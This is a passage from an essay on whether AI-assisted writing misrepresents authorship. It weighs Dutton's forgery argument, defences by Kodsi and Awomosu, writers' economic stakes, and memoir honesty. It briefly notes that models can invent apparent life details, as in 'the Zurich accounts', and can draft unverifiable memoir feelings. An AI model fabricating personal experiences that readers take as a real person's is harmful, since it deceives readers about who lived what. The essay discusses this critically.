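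Denis Dutton's answer in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) suits this case better. He held that every work of art is partly a performance, in which the artist solves problems with the means available, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. In his example, a listener raves about a pianist's speed on a recording until a friend explains that engineers sped up the tape. The pianist never played that fast, though the recording sounds the same as before.

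Readers who admired Paul for thinking of the stale bread were likewise admiring something he didn't do. The poem can still move them, and they could admire it as a machine's work if they knew a machine wrote it. Dutton's argument also doesn't require Paul to be bereaved. A poet who had lost nobody might have achieved more by imagining the loss. Samuel Johnson complained of Milton's elegy *Lycidas* that "where there is leisure for fiction there is little grief". He may have been right about Milton, but generations of readers have admired the poem without needing to believe that Milton was grieving.

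### Three defences of writing with AI

Daniel Kodsi, editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks that people overrate self-expression. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, a reply on a blog about academic writing, quotes his argument at length. He argues that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, dictionaries and stock phrases, and he regards AI as another such aid. He thinks the point of writing is to communicate, so the first question is whether a text is true, useful, illuminating or worth reading. He allows that writing may be fundamentally self-expression in a "narrow range of cases", though he thinks even these fit the description imperfectly.

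Comparing a model to an editor or a dictionary works for some uses but not others. A dictionary gives Paul the spelling of "Thursday", but it doesn't decide that he still buys the bread. An editor might suggest cutting a fourth line, but Paul would still have written the other three. According to Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel adds that the author would have phrased each sentence a little differently, so a reader receives a different signal even if the author never notices the change.

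The blog's own reply to Kodsi concerns scholarship. Kodsi held that in academic writing "what matters is the research, not the researcher". The blogger answers that scholars publish to expose their work to correction, and that the researcher has to change a faulty method or defend a sound one. He is happy to let readers of literature ignore the author's intentions. That distinction seems right, and it leaves Kodsi's argument strongest for stories, which Kodsi includes among the things that writing communicates. A thriller that grips its readers has given them what they wanted.

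Abi Awomosu defends AI writing on nearly opposite grounds. *Writing Was Never a Test of Who Could Think*, which opens with a disclosure that AI was involved, describes AI as a medium, like print or television, that shapes people whether or not they use it. Awomosu argues that the amount of AI in a text matters less than whether the writer brought a voice and an ear. A voice is the details and feelings that only the writer could supply, and an ear is the ability to hear when AI has flattened the prose. Someone who dictates for twenty minutes on a walk and someone who pastes in the answer to a prompt may use AI equally heavily and get very different results. WisBlawg's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026), from a law library, endorses this test for legal research too.

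Awomosu also argues that suspicion falls on outsiders, such as people who learned formal English from books, and that some now write worse on purpose to avoid accusations. If so, efforts to detect machine text are damaging the evidence they are meant to protect, because a deliberate typo also gives a false picture of its author.

The test is a sensible guide for writers, but it doesn't support the content view, even though people cite it under titles like WisBlawg's. Awomosu says that a writer's purpose "is not in the text" but in the person who produced it, and wants readers to ask whether somebody was present, which is a question about the author. Readers also can't apply the test reliably, because a model can invent details that seem to come from someone's life, like those the Zurich accounts made up and the bread here.

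The third defence is an attack on the critics. The newsletter From the New World argues that many professional writers have spent their lives competing on style instead of substance, and now defend their position because machines can copy the style. It compares them to carriage drivers who insist that carriages are morally superior to cars. The newsletter was criticising the writer Erik Hoel, who had turned down a proposal for a book club led by an AI version of himself.

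Writers do have a lot to lose. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81, while the writers in their study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The machine's text would still need a lot of steering and editing to become a novel. But a financial interest doesn't make the writers' argument wrong, and when they judged blind, those same writers often chose the machine's text. The people who marked down poems labelled as AI-written had no such interest.

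The charge is also odd coming from someone who holds the content view, since accepting it means discounting what critics say because of who they are and what they want. If that is fair, readers may also consider who wrote any other text and what that person wants. The newsletter also concedes that style matters in writing as much as substance, if not more, which makes it hard to argue that a machine can replace a writer's style without loss.

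### Novels and memoirs

Most of these arguments assume that the author may invent the "I" on the page, which a memoirist may not do. James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces* (2003) was sold as a true account of addiction and included about three months in jail. After readers learned in 2006 that Frey had spent only a few hours in custody, his publisher offered refunds. The text had not changed, and readers would not have expected refunds for an invented jail term in a novel. Frey said that he had first offered the book to publishers as a novel.

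Someone who signs a machine-written novel therefore makes no false claim about their life, though they still claim credit for writing it. But if the jacket says that the author drew on ten years as a nurse, readers will believe the details of the ward partly for that reason, and they will be misled if a model made up those details. A poem like Paul's falls between these two cases, because poets are free to invent a speaker but many readers assume they haven't.

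One of the people Awomosu addresses has been carrying a memoir for eleven years. The first chapters came out over two nights, after a conversation with an AI, and the writer now feels like a thief and can't tell whose words they are. Readers won't be deceived about the events if they happened as described, and many published memoirs were worded by a ghostwriter. But a memoir also reports what its author noticed and felt, and a model's draft of this is unusually hard to check. Suppose the draft includes the sentence "I knew even then that my father was afraid of me." No record can confirm it. The writer may find it so apt that it begins to feel like a memory, and may then sincerely vouch for it. An early draft or a recording of the writer talking, made before the model was used, would at least show whether the writer already had the thought.
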